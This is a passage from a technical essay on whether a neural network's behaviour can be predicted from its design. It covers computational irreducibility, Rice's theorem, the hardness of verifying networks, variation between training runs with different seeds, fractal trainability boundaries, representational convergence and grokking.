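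That conclusion is hard to reconcile with his earlier posts, in which he held that knowing the type of design was not enough to know the behaviour. His evidence that swarm relaxation is stable was that about seven billion examples already existed, namely people. People show that such systems can be flexible and take account of context, but not that every system of the type will be benign, or that a machine that knows its reasoning is fallible will want to change its goals. Loosemore thought swarm relaxation had more in common with neural networks than with logical AI, so experiments on trained networks can test whether his confidence was justified.

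### Computational irreducibility

Computational irreducibility is the best-known theoretical support for the claim that nobody can derive the whole from the parts. A process is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find its outcome is to run it step by step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram developed the idea by studying cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all follow the same local rule. Examples include the Game of Life and Rule 110, which Hiesinger compared with brain growth.

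The simplest family has a single row of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Two of them are shown here, with 1 for black and 0 for white:

| Three cells in the row above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
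|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell under rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New cell under rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rule 128 has an obvious shortcut. A cell is black after 1,000 steps only if the 2,001 cells nearest to its position in the first row were all black. Checking those cells replaces the million cell updates needed to work through the intermediate rows. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random and has no such obvious shortcut. Wolfram conjectured that most of the rules with complicated behaviour are irreducible.

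Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, pointed out that scientists rarely want to know every detail. The two physicists therefore looked for a coarser description of each automaton that would follow a simple rule of its own. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and gave each block a single colour, according to some labelling *P*. The coarse description works if a second rule, *B*, satisfies

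*P*(*A*ᴺ(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)) = *B*(*P*(*x*₁), *P*(*x*₂), *P*(*x*₃))

for all possible neighbouring blocks *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. On the left, the original rule *A* runs for *N* steps, and the labelling then gives the middle block its colour. On the right, the labelling comes first and the coarse rule runs for one step. If the two sides always agree, anyone interested only in the coarse picture can skip the detailed calculation.

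For rule 146, Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. This works because, as can be checked by hand, three black cells in a row can appear only beneath five, five only beneath seven, and seven only beneath nine. So a block is all black after three steps only if it and the blocks on either side were all black to begin with, which is rule 128 applied to blocks. A solid stretch of 3,000 black cells in the first row will shrink to 1,200 after 900 steps, however confusing the pattern around it becomes.

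With this method, Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. The search was laborious because even blocks of four cells can be labelled black or white in 65,534 ways, excluding the two that give every block the same colour. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images or colour reversals. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that these rules failed only because computing power was limited. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) used a search that abandons a labelling as soon as it breaks the condition. They extended the search to blocks of seven cells and found 56 new links between pairs of rules, all with blocks of five or six cells. They could not prove that the list was complete.

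A coarse description can itself be hard to predict, though, so the 240 rules are not necessarily all predictable. Rule 105, for example, becomes rule 150, which is about as complex. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably irreducible, and the simple description they found for it is almost empty. Rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so a labelling that marks only this sequence gives a blank row at every step after the first.

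Even the forecast for rule 146 is often uninformative. If the colours in the first row are random, a given block has one chance in 512 of being all black three steps later, so the coarse picture soon turns almost all white. Israeli and Goldenfeld argued in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that nearly every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale, but that description may leave out what the observer wanted to know.

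These results count against the general inference that a system with complicated parts must be unpredictable as a whole. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* describes an approach in which a self-organising system becomes more predictable as order forms, because its information content falls. Training also has large-scale regularities, such as the scaling laws that forecast a language model's average error. But a designer cannot use average error to predict whether a model will give dangerous advice. That would require a regularity that covers dangerous advice specifically.

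It is also uncertain whether training is computationally irreducible. Because gradient descent keeps reducing the error, designers can often foresee that a network will become good at its training task without predicting any of its parameter values. Irreducibility would prevent them from working out every detail in advance, but not from predicting the features that a training procedure reliably produces.

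### What Rice's theorem rules out

Irreducibility concerns how long a process takes, whereas Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns questions that no procedure can settle, however long it runs. The theorem applies to properties of what a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. For any non-trivial property, no algorithm can correctly determine for *every* possible program whether it has the property.

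No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it prints the word *attack* for at least one input. Suppose one could. For any program, we could write a second one that runs the first with its output hidden and then prints *attack*. The second program would print the word only if the first eventually stops, so the algorithm could be used to determine whether any program stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

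The theorem is compatible with knowing what many programs will do, though it is often taken to rule this out. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print *hello* will clearly never print *attack*. A checker can also avoid ever giving a wrong answer if it may sometimes answer "don't know", and engineers can choose to write only programs that it can approve. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

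A single trained network always finishes, because it performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions to produce an output. If it can receive only finitely many inputs, someone could in principle settle any checkable question about its outputs by trying every input. The same is true of a chatbot that writes one word fragment after another, up to a maximum length. Rice's theorem becomes relevant again if the network controls a computer with unlimited memory and no time limit. Adding a time limit would make the number of cases to check finite again.

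### Finite but out of reach

Checking every possible input can be infeasible even when the number of inputs is finite. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, about the size of the handwritten digits used to test small networks, has 784 pixels, so there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, such images. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10²¹⁰ years.

We can sometimes prove how a system will behave without trying every input. After a successful run, the two-unit network described earlier outputs *x* when one unit is active and −*x* when the other is. Checking these two cases is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 2 for any of the infinitely many inputs between −2 and 2.

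The same method works for larger networks of these units, called rectified linear units or ReLUs. Each unit is either active or outputs zero. Once a checker has fixed the state of every unit, what remains is a linear algebra problem that computers solve quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 10⁹⁰, and large models have vastly more units. Good verification programs rule out many combinations at once, but they aren't guaranteed to do so for every network.

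The difficulty lies in the problem itself, not just in a shortage of clever programs. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be three pixels, each 1 if black and 0 if white. A unit that computes max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 if *c* is black while *a* and *b* are white, and 0 otherwise. It therefore detects any violation of the condition "*a* is black, or *b* is black, or *c* is white". If a network has one such unit for each condition in a long list and adds up their outputs, the total is zero only for an image that meets every condition. Finding out whether such an image exists is a classic problem in computer science, and a fast method that could check this for every ReLU network would solve every problem of that type.

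Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm that a given input breaks a rule, but a fast method guaranteed to find such an input whenever one exists would also provide fast methods for thousands of other hard problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method is possible. But this result concerns the worst cases. A particular trained network may be much easier to check than one built to encode a puzzle, and people can also estimate a network's behaviour from its parameters without proving anything.

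If training is irreducible, a network's behaviour would be unpredictable from its design. Verification is also difficult, so it is hard to establish how a finished network will behave on new inputs. But neither irreducibility nor the difficulty of verification shows that designers can predict nothing useful, so the strong claim that behaviour cannot be derived from the design doesn't follow. The weaker claim that no general method will produce the complete behaviour of every system with practical resources still holds.

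### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He cites both Rice and Wolfram, and defines unpredictability as the inability to "precisely and consistently predict" an intelligent system's specific actions, even by someone who knows its final goals. His summary of Rice's theorem omits the requirement that one method must work for every program. This wrongly makes the theorem seem to prevent anyone from establishing the behaviour of any particular program.

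His own proof doesn't depend on Rice's theorem. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition.

The proof applies best to someone who has to predict every decision by thinking alone. But an engineer with a copy of a deterministic system can run it on the same input and learn exactly what it will do, even if the engineer couldn't have reached the decision unaided. Someone less able than the system can also predict some of its decisions, just as a weak chess player can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen.

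Yampolskiy's examples also show that a system can be unpredictable without being self-organised. Deep Blue's engineers wrote most of the program themselves, yet they did not know which move it would choose on each turn, only that it would presumably try to win. Yampolskiy accepts that people can often foresee outcomes without foreseeing the steps, and that better-than-random statistical prediction is possible. He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld as a demonstration of predictability.

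He therefore concludes that "100% safe AI" is impossible but that safer AI is possible. The first claim needs the further premise that safety depends on predicting specific actions. Deep Blue's engineers did not need to know which move it would pick to be sure that the move would be legal, because the program generated its options from the rules of chess. Wilson wanted a similar bound on an AI's goals. Such a bound is hard to set for general-purpose systems because nobody has specified harmless behaviour as exactly as the rules of chess specify legal moves. This specification problem is serious, but neither Rice's theorem nor the argument about superior intelligence shows that it has no solution.

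### From unpredictable to impossible

The argument overreaches most clearly when people use it to claim that nobody can build human-level AI. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, reason that the only way to engineer such a system is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. This would require a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves, and they hold that nobody can build such a model for any complex system, including the brain. They conclude that human-level AI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, and that engineers will never build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow.

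William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also worked, objected in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that they had shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematics. They repeatedly wrote that no "existing" or "known" kind of model would work, so someone might still invent one that does. They also came close to defining complex systems as ones that people cannot model, while the experts they cited described such systems as algorithmic.

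Rapaport also questioned why anyone would need a perfect emulation. Most AI researchers want to reproduce only what a brain achieves, not how it achieves it. Landgrebe and Smith asked for self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are far less reliable than that. Rapaport thought the total number of serious accidents was a better test, even if automated cars had some kinds of accident that people do not.

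The argument makes a more basic mistake in assuming that engineers must be able to predict a system before they can build it. Engineers can train a neural network to translate or chat without having a model that predicts its replies. Loosemore started from much the same view of complex systems as Landgrebe and Smith, but he insisted that people could build artificial general intelligence. He thought, however, that they could not guarantee its behaviour beforehand.

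## How much does the outcome of training depend on chance?

If two training runs share an architecture, data and objective but produce models that behave differently, nobody could have derived that behaviour from the design alone. At best, a designer could have predicted how often each result would occur. Researchers can therefore repeat a training run with only the random seed changed to measure part of the unpredictability that Loosemore argued for. Average scores on familiar kinds of test barely change between such runs, but behaviour on unusual inputs sometimes varies enormously.

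### How a small head start grows

Small differences in the starting parameters or the order of the data can grow during training through positive feedback, just as a slightly stronger scent on one trail can attract more ants, which then strengthen it.

Suppose a network is trained to recognise cows from pictures in which every cow stands on grass and nothing else does. Shape and background are equally useful clues, and the network has one path for each. A path's input is 1 if its clue is present and 0 if not, and the path multiplies this input by three weights in a row. The network adds the two results, and the output should be 1 for a cow. The three weights in the shape path all start at 0.011, and those in the background path start at 0.010.

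The slope of the error with respect to any weight is (output − 1) × (the product of the other two weights in its path). The first update to each weight is therefore proportional to 0.011² in the shape path and 0.010² in the background path. The shape path's weights are 10 per cent larger but get a 21 per cent larger update, so the gap widens. If *s* is a weight in the shape path and *b* is one in the background path, 1/*b* − 1/*s* stays at about 9.1 throughout training, provided the steps are small. The weights stop changing when *s* is nearly 1 and *b* is about 0.1. The shape path then supplies 0.999 of the output and the background path 0.001.

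If the two starting values had been swapped, the network would have relied mainly on the background path instead. Both networks classify every training picture correctly, but for a picture of a cow on a beach, the original network outputs 0.999 and the one with swapped values outputs 0.001.

Real networks have far more paths, and the work is divided among them in more complicated ways, but training can still settle on either of two clues whenever the data doesn't distinguish between them.

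### Changing one weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how small a change to a network can be and still affect the outcome of training. They copied an image-recognition network, altered the copy slightly, and trained both on the same batches in the same order, with all other randomness removed. They then mixed the two networks' parameters in various proportions and measured how far the mixture's error rose above that of the originals. A large rise, called a barrier, means that the two networks reached solutions that can't be combined in this way.

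Changing a single weight at the start was enough to create a barrier. In the two-unit network described earlier, different seeds could give the same solution with the units' roles swapped. Kwok and colleagues checked for this by renumbering the units so that the networks matched as closely as possible, but the barriers remained. A better matching method might find a correspondence, although they thought this unlikely.

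The extreme sensitivity is brief, and the same alterations had much less effect when made only 0.5 per cent of the way through training. A wider, shallower network and a slower initial increase in the learning rate also reduced the sensitivity at the start, but didn't remove it. The two copies didn't move apart exponentially, although the comparison with chaotic weather would suggest that they should. Networks that had already been through one round of training were orders of magnitude more stable, though for some language models a longer first round made later fine-tuning less stable.

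### Equal scores, different behaviour

A barrier shows that two networks differ inside, but people who use them care about behaviour. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run began with the same copy of BERT, and only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer changed.

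On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Random guessing would be right half the time, but the networks' scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with an average of 19. Most of the networks had evidently learned the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other made from the same words.

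Some of the failures did not depend on chance. No network scored above 4 per cent on passive sentences, which required recognising that "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers". On the ordinary test, all 100 networks answered the same 6,526 of 9,815 examples correctly and the same 526 incorrectly.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that training could reach many equally good solutions and that small accidents determined which one it reached. Later work fits this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), grouping the 100 networks by how well they handled such sentences gives nearly the same two groups as grouping them by whether a barrier separates them.

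*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different systems that do equally well on fresh data from the same source. The paper distinguishes this from cases in which the data favour the wrong clue. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every run on such data should produce a system that relies on the same wrong clue, whereas only some runs of an underspecified procedure do.

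D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier 50 times. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points between runs. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A run's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. Ten networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease also differed more from one another on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on images from familiar cameras. The evidence on skin conditions was weaker. Accuracy for some skin types varied noticeably between runs, but sampling noise could explain most of this variation.

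Some of the variation between runs is sampling noise, because a network can be lucky with the particular questions in a test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated figure for an unlimited supply of similar questions was only 0.21 points. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation came from real differences between the trained networks. Small gaps between runs on an ordinary test may therefore reflect only the choice of questions, but a range from 0 to 66 per cent is far too wide for sampling noise to explain.

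The pattern also appears in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model containing a two-billion-parameter language model six times, each with a different seed. All six runs began with identical parameters, so the seed mainly affected the order of the recordings. On audiobook speech like the training data, the share of words that the systems got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, it differed by 8.57 points, and the run that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. In one comparison, the seed accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in how unequally the systems served different ethnic groups, while a design choice, how coarsely the system compressed the audio, accounted for 8 per cent.

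Designers can reduce this kind of variation. When Ginjala and colleagues roughly doubled the training speech and made it more varied, the seed mattered much less, though it still had some effect. Repeating the same recordings more times did not help. In the cow example, the equivalent would be adding a few photographs of cows on beaches.

### Language models trained many times

Fine-tuning runs start from a shared model, which might hide some of the effects of chance. Repeating a language model's full training is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 complete training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size had similar average accuracy whatever the seed, and went through the same phases of learning at about the same training steps.

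Their individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On school-level science questions it settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of them. Models this small get many of the questions wrong, and guesses change easily, so larger models may agree more.

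In two of the 50 runs, both at the largest model size, the error jumped suddenly during training, and the models finished well behind the others. Statistics computed from the parameters could identify these runs, but not reliably until 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps were complete, which was too late to be much use.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared three random seeds at three billion parameters to test whether language models benefit from some initial training on artificial data. For each category of practical task, the effect had the same direction under all three seeds. On a grammar test, it ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a researcher with only one run could have concluded that the artificial data helped or that it hurt. The seed also affects fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026),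 it changed a benchmark score by about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked for the cause in an artificial world they fully understood. They trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without supplying coordinates. They then trained each model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the training examples for this task, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

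The models' errors at the end of the first stage were within 5 per cent of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30 per cent, and just two of those were among the 27 with the lowest error. Yang and Park also combined the starting parameters of some runs with the data order of others, and found that neither made a run good by itself.

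The successful models had a better internal map of the cities. When Yang and Park fed the true coordinates into a model's internal layers, accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 17 to 90 per cent, while scrambled coordinates left it at 17. Training an unlucky model to imitate a lucky model's internal activity raised its accuracy to about 28 per cent, but training it to imitate only the lucky model's outputs left it at 7. Two models can therefore give very similar answers and still differ in what they can learn next. Yang and Park repeated the imitation experiment with real language models of 160 million and 410 million parameters and again found that the benefit came from imitating internal activity.

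### The fractal boundary

Designers choose the learning rate, but a small change to it can matter as much as a change of seed. If the rate is too high, each step overshoots and the error grows without limit. There may be no clean line between the settings that work and those that fail.

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped the boundary between learning rates at which training succeeds and those at which it fails, using a tiny network with 16 hidden units. He gave the network's two layers separate learning rates and trained it once for every combination on a fine grid, always with the same starting parameters and data. However far he magnified the boundary, over more than ten powers of ten, regions of success and failure remained intricately interleaved. This held in all six versions of the experiment, including one with a single training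 example.

Fractal dimension measures how intricate a boundary is. It is 1 for a smooth curve and approaches 2 for a line so twisted that it almost fills an area. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) puts the dimensions of the boundaries in Sohl-Dickstein's results between 1.17 and 1.98, and reports fractal-like boundaries for transformers of the kind used in chatbots.

Close to such a boundary, a designer may have to run the training to find out whether it will work. This is the closest that experiments on training come to Wolfram's irreducibility, but it applies only near the boundary. Well inside the region where training succeeds, a small change in the learning rate doesn't cause failure. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which regions to examine, and he points out that parts of the boundary must be smooth. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the second layer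 learns, and an exact formula describes the result.

Even a simple system can have a fractal boundary. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produces one by adding a ripple to an otherwise smooth error curve. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best settings are usually near the edge of instability, so designers can't just stay far from it.

### The edge of stability

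Training also has a regularity that anyone can calculate beforehand. Take a single parameter *w* with error *E* = ½*hw*². The number *h* is the curvature, which says how quickly the slope changes, and the slope itself is *hw*. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

new *w* = *w* − η*hw* = (1 − η*h*)*w*

Every step multiplies *w* by the same number, 1 − η*h*. The parameter approaches its best value, zero, only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires *h* to be less than 2/η. With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20:

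| Curvature *h* | Multiplier | Behaviour of *w* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | Halves at every step |
| 15 | −0.5 | Overshoots zero each time, but by less and less |
| 20 | −1 | Jumps between two values forever |
| 21 | −1.1 | Overshoots by more each time, and is 117 times its starting size after 50 steps |

In a neural network, the curvature depends on the direction and changes as the parameters change. Researchers call the curvature in the most steeply curved direction the sharpness. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that in practice the curvature adjusts to the learning rate, whereas textbooks advised finding the curvature first and then choosing a learning rate low enough for it. Sharpness rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there while the error continues to fall unevenly.

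For most of training, the steps that reduce the error also increase the sharpness, which *Self-Stabilization* (2022) calls progressive sharpening. The example shows how the rise can stop if *h* is adjustable too. The slope of *E* with respect to *h* is ½*w*², so each step lowers *h* by ½η*w*², which is negligible while *w* is close to zero. Once *h* rises above 2/η, *w* swings more and more widely, and the swings push *h* down until it is below the threshold again. The swings then die away, and in a real network the sharpness can resume its climb.

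The sharpness is self-organised in the ordinary sense. Nobody sets it. It results from the interaction of all the parameters, and two opposing feedbacks hold it in place. Yet designers can predict its value from the learning rate they chose. With a learning rate of 0.01, it should end up near 200, whatever the seed. Researchers learned this by measuring networks, and the 2021 paper presented it as a surprise, so a property can be simple and dependable before anyone has derived it.

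The measurements behind this forecast come from training in which every step uses all the data. With the small batches that designers normally use, something similar seems to happen, but the sharpness does not settle at 2/η. Designers also couldn't predict from the sharpness whether a network will recognise a cow on a beach.

### Do separate networks form the same representations?

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers produces for that input. Researchers can't compare the lists from two networks number by number, because the networks may use different units for the same role. Instead, they compare relations between inputs, such as which pictures each network places close together.

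Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that AI models are becoming more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, and are converging on a shared statistical representation of reality. They found this trend even between models trained only on images and models trained only on text. If they are right, the world determines much of a network's internal organisation, which leaves less to chance.

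The main measure used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, the researchers listed the ten other pictures that an image model placed nearest to it, and the ten other captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. They then counted how many of the listed pictures had their captions on the second list. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, objected that large networks can look alike by chance. Longer lists of numbers raise some similarity scores even for unrelated data, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the captions, then corrected for it. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45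 on one measure of overall layout, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction for picking the best layer can itself remove a trend, so overall convergence is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) takes the middle position that networks come to share relations between items more than exact distances.

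Even the agreement between models about which items are neighbours is only approximate. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, which gave every picture much closer neighbours. The overlap between an image model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 13.5 to 0.8 per cent. Both kinds of model group cars with cars, but the image model may put a car next to others in the same pose, and the language model next to others of the same make.

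The most relevant comparison for the question of chance is between networks of the same kind, which agree far more closely than networks of different kinds. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models ranked the similarity of items within a category, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that representations of grammar and meaning were similar across training runs with different random seeds.

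Some recent work finds a closer match between images and text. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data depict the same world and their training examples pair up the same states of it. A rotation changes the numbers in a representation but not the distances between its points, so networks that differ only by a rotation have the same organisation. Real pictures and text only partly meet those conditions. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), researchers tested the idea by taking the internal direction that makes a text-only model more likely to produce a certain word, rotating it, and adding it to a model that describes pictures. The second model then reported a different object in the picture.

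Two networks can also appear to differ because of the tool used to compare them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to split a larger one's activity into readable features. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model with different random seeds, and in one case only 30 per cent of the features matched. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that fail to reappear have little effect individually. Finding different features in two networks is therefore weak evidence that the networks work differently.

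High average similarity between representations is compatible with the failures that McCoy and colleagues and Yang and Park found. A similarity score covers many mostly ordinary inputs, while the answer to a single unusual question may depend on one detail of how a representation is arranged. Runs tend to share whatever the objective and data constrain throughout training, including average accuracy, the order in which basic skills form and the broad arrangement of concepts. They differ in what the data leave open, such as which of two equally good clues a network relies on, and therefore give different answers to many individual questions. A few runs also fail outright.

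The odds of each result can still be stable enough to forecast. Anyone who repeated Yang and Park's experiment should expect about one model in twenty to reach 30 per cent on the mixed questions, but a model's low error would be a poor reason to expect it to be one of them. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once sees just one of the possible results and has no other runs to compare it with.

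## Why do some abilities appear abruptly, and can they be forecast?

Before an expensive training run, a company would like to know what the model will be able to do. Average error is a limited guide because it usually falls smoothly, while a particular ability can be absent for most of a training run and then appear within a small part of it, or be absent from every model below a certain size. In the simplest networks that show such jumps, a formula gives the time of each jump before training starts, even though the jumps look like the clearest examples of behaviour that cannot be predicted from the design.

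### A sudden change that a formula predicts

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks with one hidden layer whose units only multiply and add. These linear networks can learn only simple relationships, but during training their performance still plateaus for long periods and then improves rapidly.

Such a network learns a set of patterns, each linking a group of input features to a group of output features. In data about living things, one pattern might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one birds from fish. Each pattern has a strength, *s*, that can be calculated from the data. In the network, the pattern's strength, *a*, starts at a tiny value, *a*₀, and training raises it towards *s*.

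The signal for a pattern passes through two weights in a row, one in each layer. If both equal *w*, then *a* = *w*². The error is ½(*s* − *w*²)², and its slope with respect to either weight is −*w*(*s* − *w*²). With small steps, each weight therefore grows at a rate of *w*(*s* − *w*²)/τ, where τ is one divided by the learning rate. Because *a* is the square of *w*, it grows 2*w* times as fast:

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

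The solution is

*a*(*t*) = *s* · e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

With τ = 1 and *a*₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned at *t* ≈ 3.45 and one of strength 0.5 at *t* ≈ 6.2.

| Time | Strong pattern (*s* = 1), share learned | Weak pattern (*s* = 0.5), share learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 5% | 1% |
| 4 | 75% | 10% |
| 6 | 99% | 45% |
| 8 | 100% | 86% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |

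The plateau exists because the signal depends on a product of two weights. Each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, so neither changes much while both are tiny. As they grow, each speeds up the other, until *a* is close to *s* and little error remains. The strong pattern takes 2.4 units of time to reach 10 per cent of its final strength, but only another 2.2 to reach 90 per cent. A network with a single layer of weights has no such product, so its *a* follows τ d*a*/d*t* = *s* − *a*. It rises fastest at the start and has no plateau.

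To use the formula, a designer needs only *s*, which comes from the data, and *a*₀, which depends on the starting weights. The starting weights matter little, since making *a*₀ ten times smaller delays the strong pattern by just 1.15 units. Saxe and colleagues derived the formula for uncorrelated inputs and for starting weights that keep the patterns from interfering with one another. In simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights followed the formula closely. So did networks with non-linear units on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues thought this probably depended on the task.

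### Grokking

Nobody has an equally general formula for transformers, the architecture behind chatbots, but researchers have tracked some of their sudden changes by examining their internal workings. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, does badly on unseen ones for a long time, and then fairly suddenly gets those right.

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this in small transformers that learned arithmetic tables. One table was for division modulo 97, in which numbers start again from 0 after 96, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network trained on half of the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It could fill in very little of the other half before step 100,000, and took almost a million steps to complete it.

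The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. For a table of ways to rearrange five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of the entries used for training, removing another 1 per cent raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing 5 per cent would make the median time five to eight times as long. On one of the more complicated formulas, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the networks only memorised, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

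*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) fully describes the method a one-layer transformer learned for addition modulo 113 when trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two rotations. It does this at five frequencies at once, and at frequency *k* the number *a* has the angle 2π*ka*/113. To score a possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b*, the network in effect adds up cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) for the five values of *k*.

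For the right answer, all five cosines equal 1. For an answer that is wrong by 8, the cosine is 0.998 at speed 14, almost the same as for the right answer, but −0.990 at speed 35. If the five speeds counted equally, the cosines would add up to about 1.4 for the wrong answer and 5 for the right one.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could go back through training and measure how much of it was already in place. They calculated the network's error when they kept only the five speeds in its output. They also removed those speeds and calculated its error on the training sums, which showed how well it could do by memorising alone.

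| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Error on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method forms and gradually takes over on the training sums | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Drops suddenly |

The sudden improvement followed 8,000 passes of gradual construction that did not show in either the training error or the test error. Weight decay, a setting that makes training shrink every weight slightly at each step, was largely responsible. The rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it and eventually removes what memorising left behind. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar restraint. However, Power and colleagues produced their longest delay with weight decay off, so weight decay can't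 be the only possible cause.

These measurements explain the jump, but the researchers couldn't have used them to forecast it, because they needed the finished network to know which five speeds to look for. Nanda and colleagues say they had no general way to predict when such a transition would happen.

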